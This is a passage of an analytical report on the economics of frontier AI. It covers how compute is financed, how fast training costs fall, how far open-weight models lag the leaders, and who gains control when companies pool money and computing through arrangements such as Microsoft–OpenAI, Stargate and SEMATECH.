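Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. Anthropic did not have to raise the full cost itself because its lease payments attracted the capital. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2028. At the price of the first deal, that could require up to about $690 billion.

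This conclusion depends heavily on the guarantors. Investors lent only 13% of the chip money without Broadcom's promise, so the case mainly shows that they will lend to a young developer when an established supplier shares the risk. Later deals suggest that investors have not reached their limit, including another chip financing, worth $63 billion, that Broadcom announced in October, according to Hindustan Times.

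Selling shares brought in still more. Anthropic's listing in November raised $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). About $79.4 billion of that went to the company and the rest to its co-founders, who sold some of their own shares. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* reports that investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were on offer, in a week when the Nasdaq 100 index of large companies fell 4.4%. Anthropic's proceeds would pay for about 160 training runs as expensive as Grok 4's.

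### Have the hyperscalers run out of cash?

The guarantors and cloud companies are also under some strain. According to Epoch AI (2026), Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle increased their spending on property and equipment by about 70% a year from mid-2023 to early 2026, while their operating cash flow grew about 23% a year. If those trends continued, spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

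The date is a projection from accounts up to March 2026, and changing the method shifts it by about three months. On the same trends, Oracle had already crossed the line and Amazon was about to, while Alphabet and Meta would follow in 2027 and Microsoft in 2028. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell to $1.2 billion in the twelve months to March 2026 from about $26 billion a year earlier, according to The Next Web (2026). Its operating cash flow rose 30% over the same period, but its capital spending rose faster.

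All five companies remain profitable because accountants spread the price of equipment over its working life. A company that buys $100 billion of servers pays for them at once, but if it expects them to last five years, it deducts only $20 billion a year from its profits. It can report a healthy profit while spending more cash than it takes in, as long as it can cover the difference by borrowing or selling shares.

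The hyperscalers have begun to raise that money. Alphabet sold $85 billion of shares and Amazon issued bonds, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. Meta was seeking up to $95 billion from new shares in the autumn, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). When these companies' spending exceeds their cash flow, they depend on lenders and shareholders, who can refuse to provide more. That makes them more vulnerable to shifts in investor sentiment, but they are still far from the point where only a state could pay.

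Analysts expect the growth to slow anyway. In the forecasts Vanguard collected, hyperscaler spending rises to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Such forecasts have recently been too low. In January 2026, Wall Street analysts expected about $485 billion of AI capital spending for the year, and by July they expected about $730 billion.

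If total spending leveled off, the leading developers could still grow for a while by taking a larger share of the world's computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If their combined share started at 20% and rose by a third each year, it would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, their compute could grow only about as fast as the world's. Epoch AI calculates that the world would have to more than double its capital spending on AI every year to keep their compute growing fourfold a year.

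### The yearly cost of five gigawatts

How large a computing budget can revenue support? At Epoch AI's $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year per gigawatt, a five-gigawatt site would cost $190 billion to build. If the owner writes that off evenly over five years, the yearly cost is

$190 billion / 5 + 5 × $0.9 billion = $42.5 billion

before interest. If the owner borrowed the whole price and repaid it steadily over the five years, the debt would average about $95 billion. At the rates that Anthropic's chip lenders charge, 5.75% to 8.5%, interest would add roughly $5.5 billion to $8 billion a year.

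The $42.5 billion is about nine times what Anthropic earned in 2025. It is 63% of what the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter 2026 pace, and slightly more than OpenAI's reported run rate in August. Anthropic was already spending on compute at a rate of almost $40 billion a year in that quarter. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that each company would reach five or six gigawatts by the end of 2026, so the example is close to what they now use.

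Writing everything off over five years is a simplification, because buildings and power connections outlast chips. If computing hardware makes up 70% of the price and lasts five years, while the rest lasts fifteen, the yearly cost falls to about $35 billion. If better chips make the hardware worthless after three years, the yearly cost rises to about $53 billion. The useful life of the chips therefore affects the cost more than the interest rate does.

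### What would break private funding

Developers must reserve capacity years before they know how much their customers will use. By November 2026 Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion, nearly all of it to compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months of September 2026 and about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, with most of the rest due between 2031 and 2045. About $213.8 billion is in agreements that can be terminated or depend on conditions, but some of the other contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it.

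Anthropic can meet the first year's payments. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and the listing then added $79.4 billion. But after September 2027, its committed payments average about $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. In the third quarter of 2026, it took in $1.72 of revenue for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure. To keep that ratio, it would need about $200 billion of revenue a year, nearly three times the third quarter's pace.

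Whether it gets there depends on how quickly growth slows. Revenue rose about 144% from the first quarter to the second and 47% from the second to the third. Even at the lower rate, revenue would grow 4.7-fold in a year. But Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, a rate of only 2.3-fold a year. That is slightly below the lowest published growth rate for training costs, though three months of estimates are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown. Nolan reports that discounts and cheaper new models reduced the revenue increase between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

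Amodei has described how a developer could go bankrupt by overestimating its growth. Suppose a company has $10 billion in revenue, expects ten times as much next year and commits to spending $60 billion on compute. If revenue grows only fivefold, to $50 billion, the company cannot cover its compute from revenue, let alone its wages. Despite its rapid growth, it needs new money just when investors have reason to doubt its forecasts.

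Higher interest rates would hurt developers less than a refusal to lend. In the five-gigawatt example, raising the rate from 5.75% to 8.5% adds about $2.6 billion to a yearly cost of more than $40 billion, which a developer with growing revenue could absorb. But if lenders refuse to finance the next site, the developer must pay for it with its own cash or stop expanding. Investors can change their minds quickly. Shortly before Anthropic's listing, some cut their valuation of the company from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. On the first day of trading, its shares rose by more than a third, returning its valuation to about $2 trillion.

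A failed generation of models could hurt revenue and credit. Business customers often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them after new releases, according to Sacra. A developer whose new model disappoints could therefore lose customers within months while its chip leases run for years. If only one developer fails, its rivals gain the customers and may want the chips. If models stop improving across the industry, every developer's revenue suffers and the chips' resale value probably falls. Broadcom would then have to honour its guarantees while its own chip sales were weak. Google would be exposed as a supplier and guarantor of Anthropic's infrastructure and as an investor that has put about $23 billion into the company.

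### The "backstop" episode

OpenAI's Sarah Friar said at a Wall Street Journal conference on 5 November 2025 that a federal loan guarantee, or "backstop", could make it cheaper to borrow against AI chips and let a company borrow more of the purchase price. Such loans were expensive because lenders did not know how long the chips would stay useful. Friar wrote the same day that OpenAI was not seeking a guarantee and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point.

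Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He added that the United States had at least five major frontier developers and that others would replace any that failed.

Friar was talking about cheaper borrowing and did not claim that private lenders had run out of money. Within months, Broadcom and Google were giving lenders guarantees of the kind she had described. Unlike a government, they profit directly when developers install more chips, so they have a commercial reason to take the risk. In 2026 xAI also found a private user for spare capacity, renting its whole Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

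## Do falling costs let others catch up without a giant budget?

Training a model as good as last year's best is getting cheaper, even as the leaders spend more each year to train models better than any before. A developer content with that older level can use newer chips and better methods, and can learn from what the leaders did. A government or company that cannot afford the frontier can therefore wait until today's best models cost less to match.

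Two trends lower the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance. The first is growth in hardware price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys. It has recently grown 49% a year, but unevenly. Epoch AI found almost no gain from 2023 until mid-2024, then a rough doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The second is growth in algorithmic efficiency, the performance a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, which rises when researchers find better model designs, training methods or data. Together they can cut costs very quickly. Training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023).

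### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown write a model's performance *p* as a function of the money *i* that a developer spends on training compute:

*p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*))

Here *f*<sub>h</sub> converts dollars into operations, and *f*<sub>a</sub> converts operations into performance. As both improve, a given performance takes less money, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys higher performance (the performance effect), which helps the biggest spenders too.

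Suppose a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual each keep their AI spending constant. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches a given new capability first, the company later and the individual last. By then the large investor has moved on to something better, so all three have improved but their order is the same.

The leaders also raise their spending faster than anyone else and keep their best methods secret, which widens their lead. Followers catch up fully only where better performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute gains a leader almost nothing there. In contests such as financial trading or lawsuits, a slightly better model can win most of the reward. A ministry that wants to translate its forms can therefore wait a year or two for a cheaper model, but one that must defend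 its networks against attackers with newer models may not be able to.

### How fast does the cost fall?

A capability that costs $1 billion today will cost about $110 million in two years if the cost falls threefold a year, and about $4 million if it falls sixteenfold a year. A mid-sized country could easily pay the first price, and a start-up could pay the second. Published estimates of the rate cover this whole range and more.

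Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. They estimated *k* by comparing larger and smaller models from the same family, which share the same methods. They then attributed the remaining progress at the frontier to *b*. With *k* at 0.168 and *b* rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about six, each year.

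The estimate is very uncertain because only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold fall, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. If *k* is smaller, extra compute can explain less of the progress, so the researchers must attribute more of it to better methods.

MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from a non-profit that studies the risks of AI, gives much higher figures. For each level of capability, the author fitted a line through the models that set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. The median of these lines shows the compute needed falling sixteenfold a year, and an average using the author's own weights shows it falling about sixtyfold. The author expects a fall of about twentyfold over the following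 year, with an 80% interval from twofold to two-hundredfold.

The two estimates differ mainly because they track different models. Ho and colleagues tracked the most capable models of their day, while the MIRI analysis tracked the cheapest models to reach an older level, which is more relevant to a developer trying to catch up. When Ho and colleagues instead tracked the models with the most efficient methods, their central estimate rose to ninefold. The MIRI data also cover 2023 to 2025 and include later training phases such as reinforcement learning. An older, widely cited estimate of threefold, by Ho, Besiroglu and others in 2024, covers only pre-training from 2012 to 2023.

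The highest rates probably overstate the savings. Developers of newer models may have tuned them to the benchmarks, and models that reason at length use more computing for each answer, which moves part of the cost from training to inference. Measuring from an inefficient model also inflates the rate. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, slightly outscored Grok 4 less than seven months after Grok 4's release, with about one eighty-sixth of the training compute, which implies a fall of about 3,000-fold a year. But Grok 4 was an inefficient starting point, since GPT-5 had outscored it after only a month with roughly an eighth of its compute.

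These rates also allow a rough estimate of how far a smaller developer would lag. Suppose it always has a tenth of the leader's training compute and uses equally good methods. If the leader's compute grows *c*-fold and efficiency improves *a*-fold a year, the smaller developer is ln 10 / ln(*ca*) years behind. The table uses *c* = 5, the annual growth in frontier training compute.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Basis | Cost in two years of what costs $1 billion now | Lag with a tenth of the compute |
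|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | $111 million | 10 months |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | $28 million | 8 months |
| 16-fold | MIRI Technical Governance Team, median | $4 million | 6 months |
| 60-fold | MIRI Technical Governance Team, weighted average | $0.3 million | 5 months |

Cheaper chips would cut each of these costs by a further factor of about 2.2. But if frontier costs rise 3.5-fold a year while methods improve sixfold and chips 1.49-fold, a developer with a fixed budget falls more than four months further behind each year, even though its own models keep improving.

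### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are the easiest followers to compare with the leaders, because anyone can download and test them. Epoch AI compared them using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher than the closed one. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

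The true lag is probably longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers cannot tune them for. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Leading companies also leave some of their best models unreleased. The lag changes over time. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leader pulls ahead with a new kind of model, such as one that reasons or acts as an agent, and others then learn to copy it.

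In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag in hacking skills alone. It found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, matched a four-month-old Claude model on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a Claude model almost seven months older. In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. AISI cautions that the result does not predict whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

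A later release suggests that this caution was justified, because a follower can be close on general benchmarks and much further behind on a skill that matters to a government. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled the latest models from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model fell far behind the leading US models when AISI and its American counterpart tested its hacking skills, though it beat GLM-5.2.

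Most of the measured lags are close to the table's figures for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute. Ordinary efficiency gains could therefore explain most of how quickly open models catch up, if their developers have methods as good as the leaders'.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The Chinese developer DeepSeek is the best-known example of catching up at low cost. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report, from December 2024, put the model's training cost at about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The following month DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and American technology shares fell sharply.

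The $5.6 million covered only V3's official training run. DeepSeek's report says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes the additional training that turned V3 into R1 and, because it is based on a price per chip-hour, the researchers' pay. If the final run took the same share of R&D compute as Denain and Wu found at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek's R&D compute for V3 would have cost roughly $25 million to $58 million.

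The figure is plausible as the cost of a final run. Epoch AI estimates V3's training compute at 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, that comes to $4.6 million. V3 came out 21 months after the original GPT-4 and scored higher with about a sixth of the compute, which is impressive but roughly in line with the published trends. The mistake was to compare one training run with the total budgets of American companies.

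### Training over the internet

Even a cheap run normally needs thousands of chips in one place, joined by very fast links. Some developers avoid this by letting each site train on its own for many steps before it sends a compressed update to the others. The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 this way in late 2024, using machines on three continents. The model has 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per weight per token, the run took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, a fiftieth of DeepSeek-V3's total and less than an eight-thousandth of Grok 4's.

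Spreading a training run across many locations removes the need for one giant site, but it does not reduce the number of chips or the electricity required. Grok 4's training used 246 million chip-hours, which would take 10,000 scattered H100s almost three years even if the slow connections between them caused no delays. Distributed training may matter more as a way to avoid detection. In April 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published a post on whether covert runs of this kind could undermine an international pause on AI development.

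### How many could afford a given capability?

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND paper, models how falling costs affect attempts to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. In the model, each actor compares the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring, so the authorities have more actors to watch. Enforcement may eventually take more work than the authorities can sustain, even if their policy never changes.

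Measures such as export controls on chips delay actors by raising their costs, but the delay is shorter the faster costs fall. A measure that triples the cost delays an actor by a year if costs fall threefold a year, by about seven months if they fall sixfold, and by about three months if they fall sixtyfold. Sytsma recommends using that time to build defences and to control the other things an attacker needs, which may stay scarce after the models are common.

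Under the projections in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), training at what was recently the frontier would become common, but very few developers would train at the new one. The paper projects that more than 200 notable models will have been trained with over 10<sup>26</sup> operations by the start of 2030, compared with about 30 by the start of 2027. It expects only 11 models released in 2030 to come within a factor of ten of that year's largest training run, and the number could be as low as three if spending stalls and few developers keep up.

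### What could keep followers behind?

Followers may depend on the leaders more than their low costs suggest. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up. According to the paper, there is no reason to expect them to invent better methods faster than the leaders, since experiments need compute too. They can copy published or leaked ideas, but the leaders can copy theirs as well. The remaining option is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude.

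Distillation works best when the new model is not much smaller than the original. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion weights, the score on a mathematics contest fell only from 79.8% to 72.6%. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9%. From several such cases, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can reduce the compute needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. The leaders could also block distillation by keeping their best models private or selling them only to selected customers. The followers would then have to repeat more of the research themselves and would probably fall further behind.

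Running a model still takes hardware, even when the weights are free. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills the memory of about 13 H100 chips. Two eight-chip servers would be enough, and renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $280,000 a year. A hospital group or a small ministry could afford that, but the servers could handle only a limited number of users at once. Anthropic's estimated inference bill for 2025 was nearly ten thousand times as large. Cheap models lower the bill. AISI estimated that a long hacking test cost $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at the developer's own prices and about $85 with Claude, although the Claude models got further. The richest developers can still run far more copies than anyone else.

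That advantage could make a lead of a few months much more valuable if AI takes over AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes a feedback loop in which AI systems improve the software that produces their successors, speeding up progress without new hardware. If progress became three times as fast, a six-month lead would be worth a year and a half of progress at today's pace. Epoch AI thinks the gains from AI-assisted research are noticeable so far but not decisive, and expects that to change within a few years. The gap could then widen even if followers kept their share of compute. RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that grows as the leader deploys its systems and reinvests the gains, until others can no longer catch up. Nobody has yet observed such a lead in AI, and the open-weight lag of recent years looks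 more like a temporary head start. A government that waits because the lag has been stable risks seeing it grow after deciding not to build.

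## Who gains control when companies pool their money and computers?

The third premise of the cost argument is that companies will form consortiums once none can pay alone. AI companies began pooling money and computers long before that point. An investor can supply a developer with both, as Microsoft has done for OpenAI. Several companies can set up a joint venture to own data centres, which was the plan for Stargate. Rivals can run a research consortium and share its results, as American chip makers did in SEMATECH from 1987. These arrangements divide the four powers of control in different ways, and the company that pays most does not always get most of them.

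### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in more than $13 billion by October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). That month OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must by law pursue a social purpose alongside profit. Microsoft received about 27% of it. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received 26%, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*, and kept control because it appoints the directors. Microsoft does not decide what OpenAI trains, even though its stake was slightly larger than the Foundation's.

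Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's model weights. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods end in 2030, or earlier if an independent panel confirms that OpenAI has built AGI. Weights and the code for running and adapting models do not count as research methods, so Microsoft keeps its rights to them for longer. The agreement also allows OpenAI to release open-weight models that meet certain capability criteria, so OpenAI's freedom to publish its own weights depends partly on a contract with its investor.

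Until April 2026, Microsoft had the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models to cloud customers (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft*, 2026). Microsoft and OpenAI then amended their agreement to let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud company (OpenAI, 2026). The products still appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Each company now sets terms for its own customers.

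OpenAI also pays Microsoft part of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Press reports put the share at 20%, though neither company has confirmed it. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* gives the cap as $38 billion. On those figures, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion in revenue. Microsoft keeps everything it earns from selling OpenAI models.

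OpenAI also rents computing from Microsoft. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that this rent and OpenAI's revenue share together brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. That is roughly what OpenAI would have earned in three months at its reported August run rate. Microsoft does not disclose how much of the $10 billion is rent. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI has shrunk to 24%.

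The April agreement was at least the third revision since the start of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). OpenAI could once declare on its own that it had reached AGI, which might have let it end Microsoft's rights. It gave up that power in October 2025 by accepting the independent panel. In the same agreement, OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing.

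Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, also gained the freedom to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, so it can compete with the leading developer it helped fund. Microsoft has since released seven AI models of its own, including a reasoning model that HotHardware says it trained without using OpenAI's models.

### Stargate

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025. OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, planned to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations, according to Mehr News' *چالش جدید در مسیر ابرپروژه ۵۰۰ میلیارد دلاری هوش مصنوعی آمریکا*. Mascarenhas and Efrati's *OpenAI, SoftBank Each Commit $19 Billion to Stargate Data Center Venture* reported that the two companies would together contribute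 $38 billion, less than 8% of the announced sum.

More than a year later, the joint venture had no staff and was not developing any data centres. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* attributes this to disagreements over responsibilities and structure, citing three people involved. OpenAI then tried to build data centres by itself, could not finance them, and returned to Oracle and SoftBank for separate deals with each.

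"Stargate" now refers to a collection of contracts that differ from site to site. At one site in Texas, SoftBank owns and develops the data centre, while OpenAI controls the design and has a long lease, according to Particle News. In New Mexico, a company linked to the investment firm Blue Owl is developing the site, and Oracle, the main tenant, will supply the computing to OpenAI. In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a ten-gigawatt campus in Ohio with SB Energy, a SoftBank company. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* that Nvidia will back the financing of the first five gigawatts, invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and become the campus's exclusive chip supplier.

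Under these contracts, OpenAI still chooses what to train, keeps the weights and sells access to the models. The owners receive rent, but they also affect when OpenAI can train. Oracle has warned the developer of the New Mexico site that power and permit problems may delay it beyond 2028. Mehr News reports that Oracle wants to avoid some payments if that happens, but is not trying to leave the project. OpenAI could lose computing time because of this dispute between Oracle and the developer.

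### SEMATECH

In the mid-1980s, Japanese companies overtook American ones in world chip sales. Fourteen American chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, responded by founding SEMATECH to improve manufacturing methods together. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, but at least $1 million and at most $15 million a year. The US Defense Department added about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget, until 1996.

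SEMATECH's members ran the consortium through its board. They also sent engineers to its plant in Austin, Texas, and those engineers later took what they had learned back to their employers. Members could use the results in their own factories, and the law that authorised the consortium's federal funding gave the Defense Department the same right to use them. SEMATECH sold no chips, and its members continued to compete for customers and keep their own profits.

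Each chip maker in SEMATECH saw its production process as an advantage over the others, so the consortium moved away from developing processes jointly and towards helping American equipment makers improve the machines that all the members bought. AI developers could similarly share work on cooling, chips or safety tests, but they would probably keep their training methods secret because those methods give each company an advantage over the others.

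In *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared members of the SEMATECH consortium with other American chip companies. They estimated that SEMATECH reduced its members' research spending by about 9%, or some $300 million a year. This suggests members saved money by no longer duplicating each other's work. It is not evidence that the public subsidy increased research overall.

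| Power | Microsoft and OpenAI | Stargate sites | SEMATECH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on training | OpenAI, and Microsoft for its own models | OpenAI, subject to when the sites are ready | The member companies, for joint research |
| Holding the weights | OpenAI, with Microsoft licensed until 2032 | OpenAI, on machines that others own | No weights; members and the Defense Department could use the results |
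| Setting the terms of access | Each company for its own customers | OpenAI for the models, the owners for the computing | The members, for the research results |
| Receiving the income | Both companies | OpenAI from users, the owners from rent | Each member from its own chips |

### How suppliers gain influence

Cloud partners own nearly all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and added xAI and CoreWeave as suppliers in 2026.

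A developer in this position needs a supplier's agreement whenever it wants to grow faster than its contracts allow. The supplier decides how much to build and which customers to serve first, and it can ask for shares, part of the revenue or early access to models in return for more capacity. The developer cannot leave quickly, because large sites take about two years to build and its software may need changes to run on other chips. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up about half of Anthropic's computing capacity, measured by power, at the end of 2025. Anthropic also uses chips from Google and Nvidia, which makes it easier to move work but wouldn't replace the capacity it would lose by leaving Amazon.

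In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, published a report on three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received shares and rights to part of the developers' revenue. They also had varying rights to be consulted, control certain decisions or be the exclusive supplier. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. FTC staff warned that such deals could make it harder for other developers to obtain computing and skilled staff, raise the cost of switching suppliers, and give cloud companies sensitive information about developers they compete with. The staff did not conclude that any of the partnerships broke the law.

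British regulators call this kind of position "material influence". In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained control of it, so there was no new merger to investigate.

Suppliers depend on their customers too. Microsoft would struggle to replace a customer that brings in 11% of its revenue. Oracle has a five-year, $300 billion contract with OpenAI, and its debt has passed $100 billion while its share price has roughly halved, according to Particle News. A developer with several suppliers can also negotiate better terms, as OpenAI did with Microsoft as it found other places to buy computing.

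Anthropic's deal to rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from xAI shows that an AI company will rent computing power even to a direct rival. Colossus 1 alone has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, nearly half of what Epoch AI estimates xAI had at the end of 2025. The maximum yearly rent for the whole deal is more than twice Anthropic's estimated compute spending for all of 2025. xAI has no say in what Anthropic trains, but Anthropic has to put Claude's weights on a competitor's machines to run it there, and xAI can see how much capacity Anthropic is using.

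### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

If computing and research cost enough, pooling might end with a single supplier. The economist Anton Korinek and the policy researcher Jai Vipra argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than two. The reason is that developing a model costs a great deal, while each further answer costs little. If a company spends a fixed cost *F* on development and a marginal cost *c* on each unit it sells, its average cost for *q* units is

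average cost = *F*/*q* + *c*

Suppose a frontier model costs $12 billion a year to develop and $1 per million tokens to run, and customers want 12 billion batches of a million tokens a year. One company can supply them all at an average cost of $2 per batch. If two companies each develop a model and serve half the market, their average cost is $3 because both must pay for development.

If one company wins three quarters of the market, its average cost falls to $2.33 and the other's rises to $5. At any price in between, the larger company makes a profit that it can spend on a better model, while the smaller one loses money.

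The same arithmetic makes pooling attractive, because the two companies save $12 billion a year if they develop one model together. Customers benefit if the companies then compete to sell it. If the companies instead sell it through a joint company that charges $4, customers pay more than they might have paid two competing developers whose cost was $3.

But a single supplier's cost advantage shrinks as the market grows. If customers buy ten times as much and development still costs $12 billion, the average cost is $1.10 for one company and $1.20 for each of two equal companies. The gap returns to its old size only if development costs also rise tenfold. So far, the leaders' sales have grown faster than their development costs. Anthropic's estimated R&D compute equalled about 89% of its revenue in 2025, but a frontier R&D compute budget would equal at most about 27% of its revenue at the pace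 of late 2026. The pressure towards monopoly has therefore weakened for companies that can win customers at Anthropic's rate, though it could return if their sales growth slows before the growth in their research costs does.

The example also assumes that the marginal cost stays at $1 however much a company sells. In 2026 computing power was scarce, and Epoch AI reports that the price of a chip-hour rose by about 30%. A company trying to serve the whole market would have had to outbid everyone else for chips, raising its costs.

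### Signs of competition

In a later paper, *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra describe fierce competition among the leading developers but warn that economies of scale could still tip the market towards one of them. Technical leads have often been short. For example, GPT-5 overtook Grok 4 within a month.

The commercial lead has also changed. Anthropic's revenue run rate was below OpenAI's in late 2025 but had passed it by July 2026, when Sacra estimated Anthropic's at $65 billion. Part of that lead exists because the two companies count sales through cloud platforms differently. Epoch AI's figures suggest that Anthropic keeps 20% to 40% of the price of these sales after paying for computing and the cloud company's share. If Anthropic counted only that part, its run rate would have been roughly $40 billion to $46 billion, about level with OpenAI's. In a natural monopoly, the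 company with the strongest cost advantage should not lose its lead so quickly.

Prices have also fallen. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a standard knowledge test fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens in about two years. This is weaker evidence of competition, because a monopolist whose costs fell that fast would probably cut its prices too. Anthropic's discounts in the third quarter of 2026 are more direct evidence.

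The frontier AI market looks more like competition among a few large companies than a monopoly. At least five companies have the computing power to train frontier models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Microsoft is trying to join them, and open-weight models limit what any of them can charge for older capabilities. Still, Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take a growing share of the world's computing power, and xAI's decision to rent out so much of its own may be an early sign of this trend.

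The five developers are also not fully independent of one another, since Google competes with Anthropic while supplying it with computing power and owning some of its shares. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), by the Washington national security think tank CNAS, finds meaningful concentration among both infrastructure companies and model developers. It warns that suppliers' investments in their customers may increase this concentration. CNAS adds that if one provider became too big to fail, the government could lose much of its power to make that company protect national security.

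### When does pooling become collusion?

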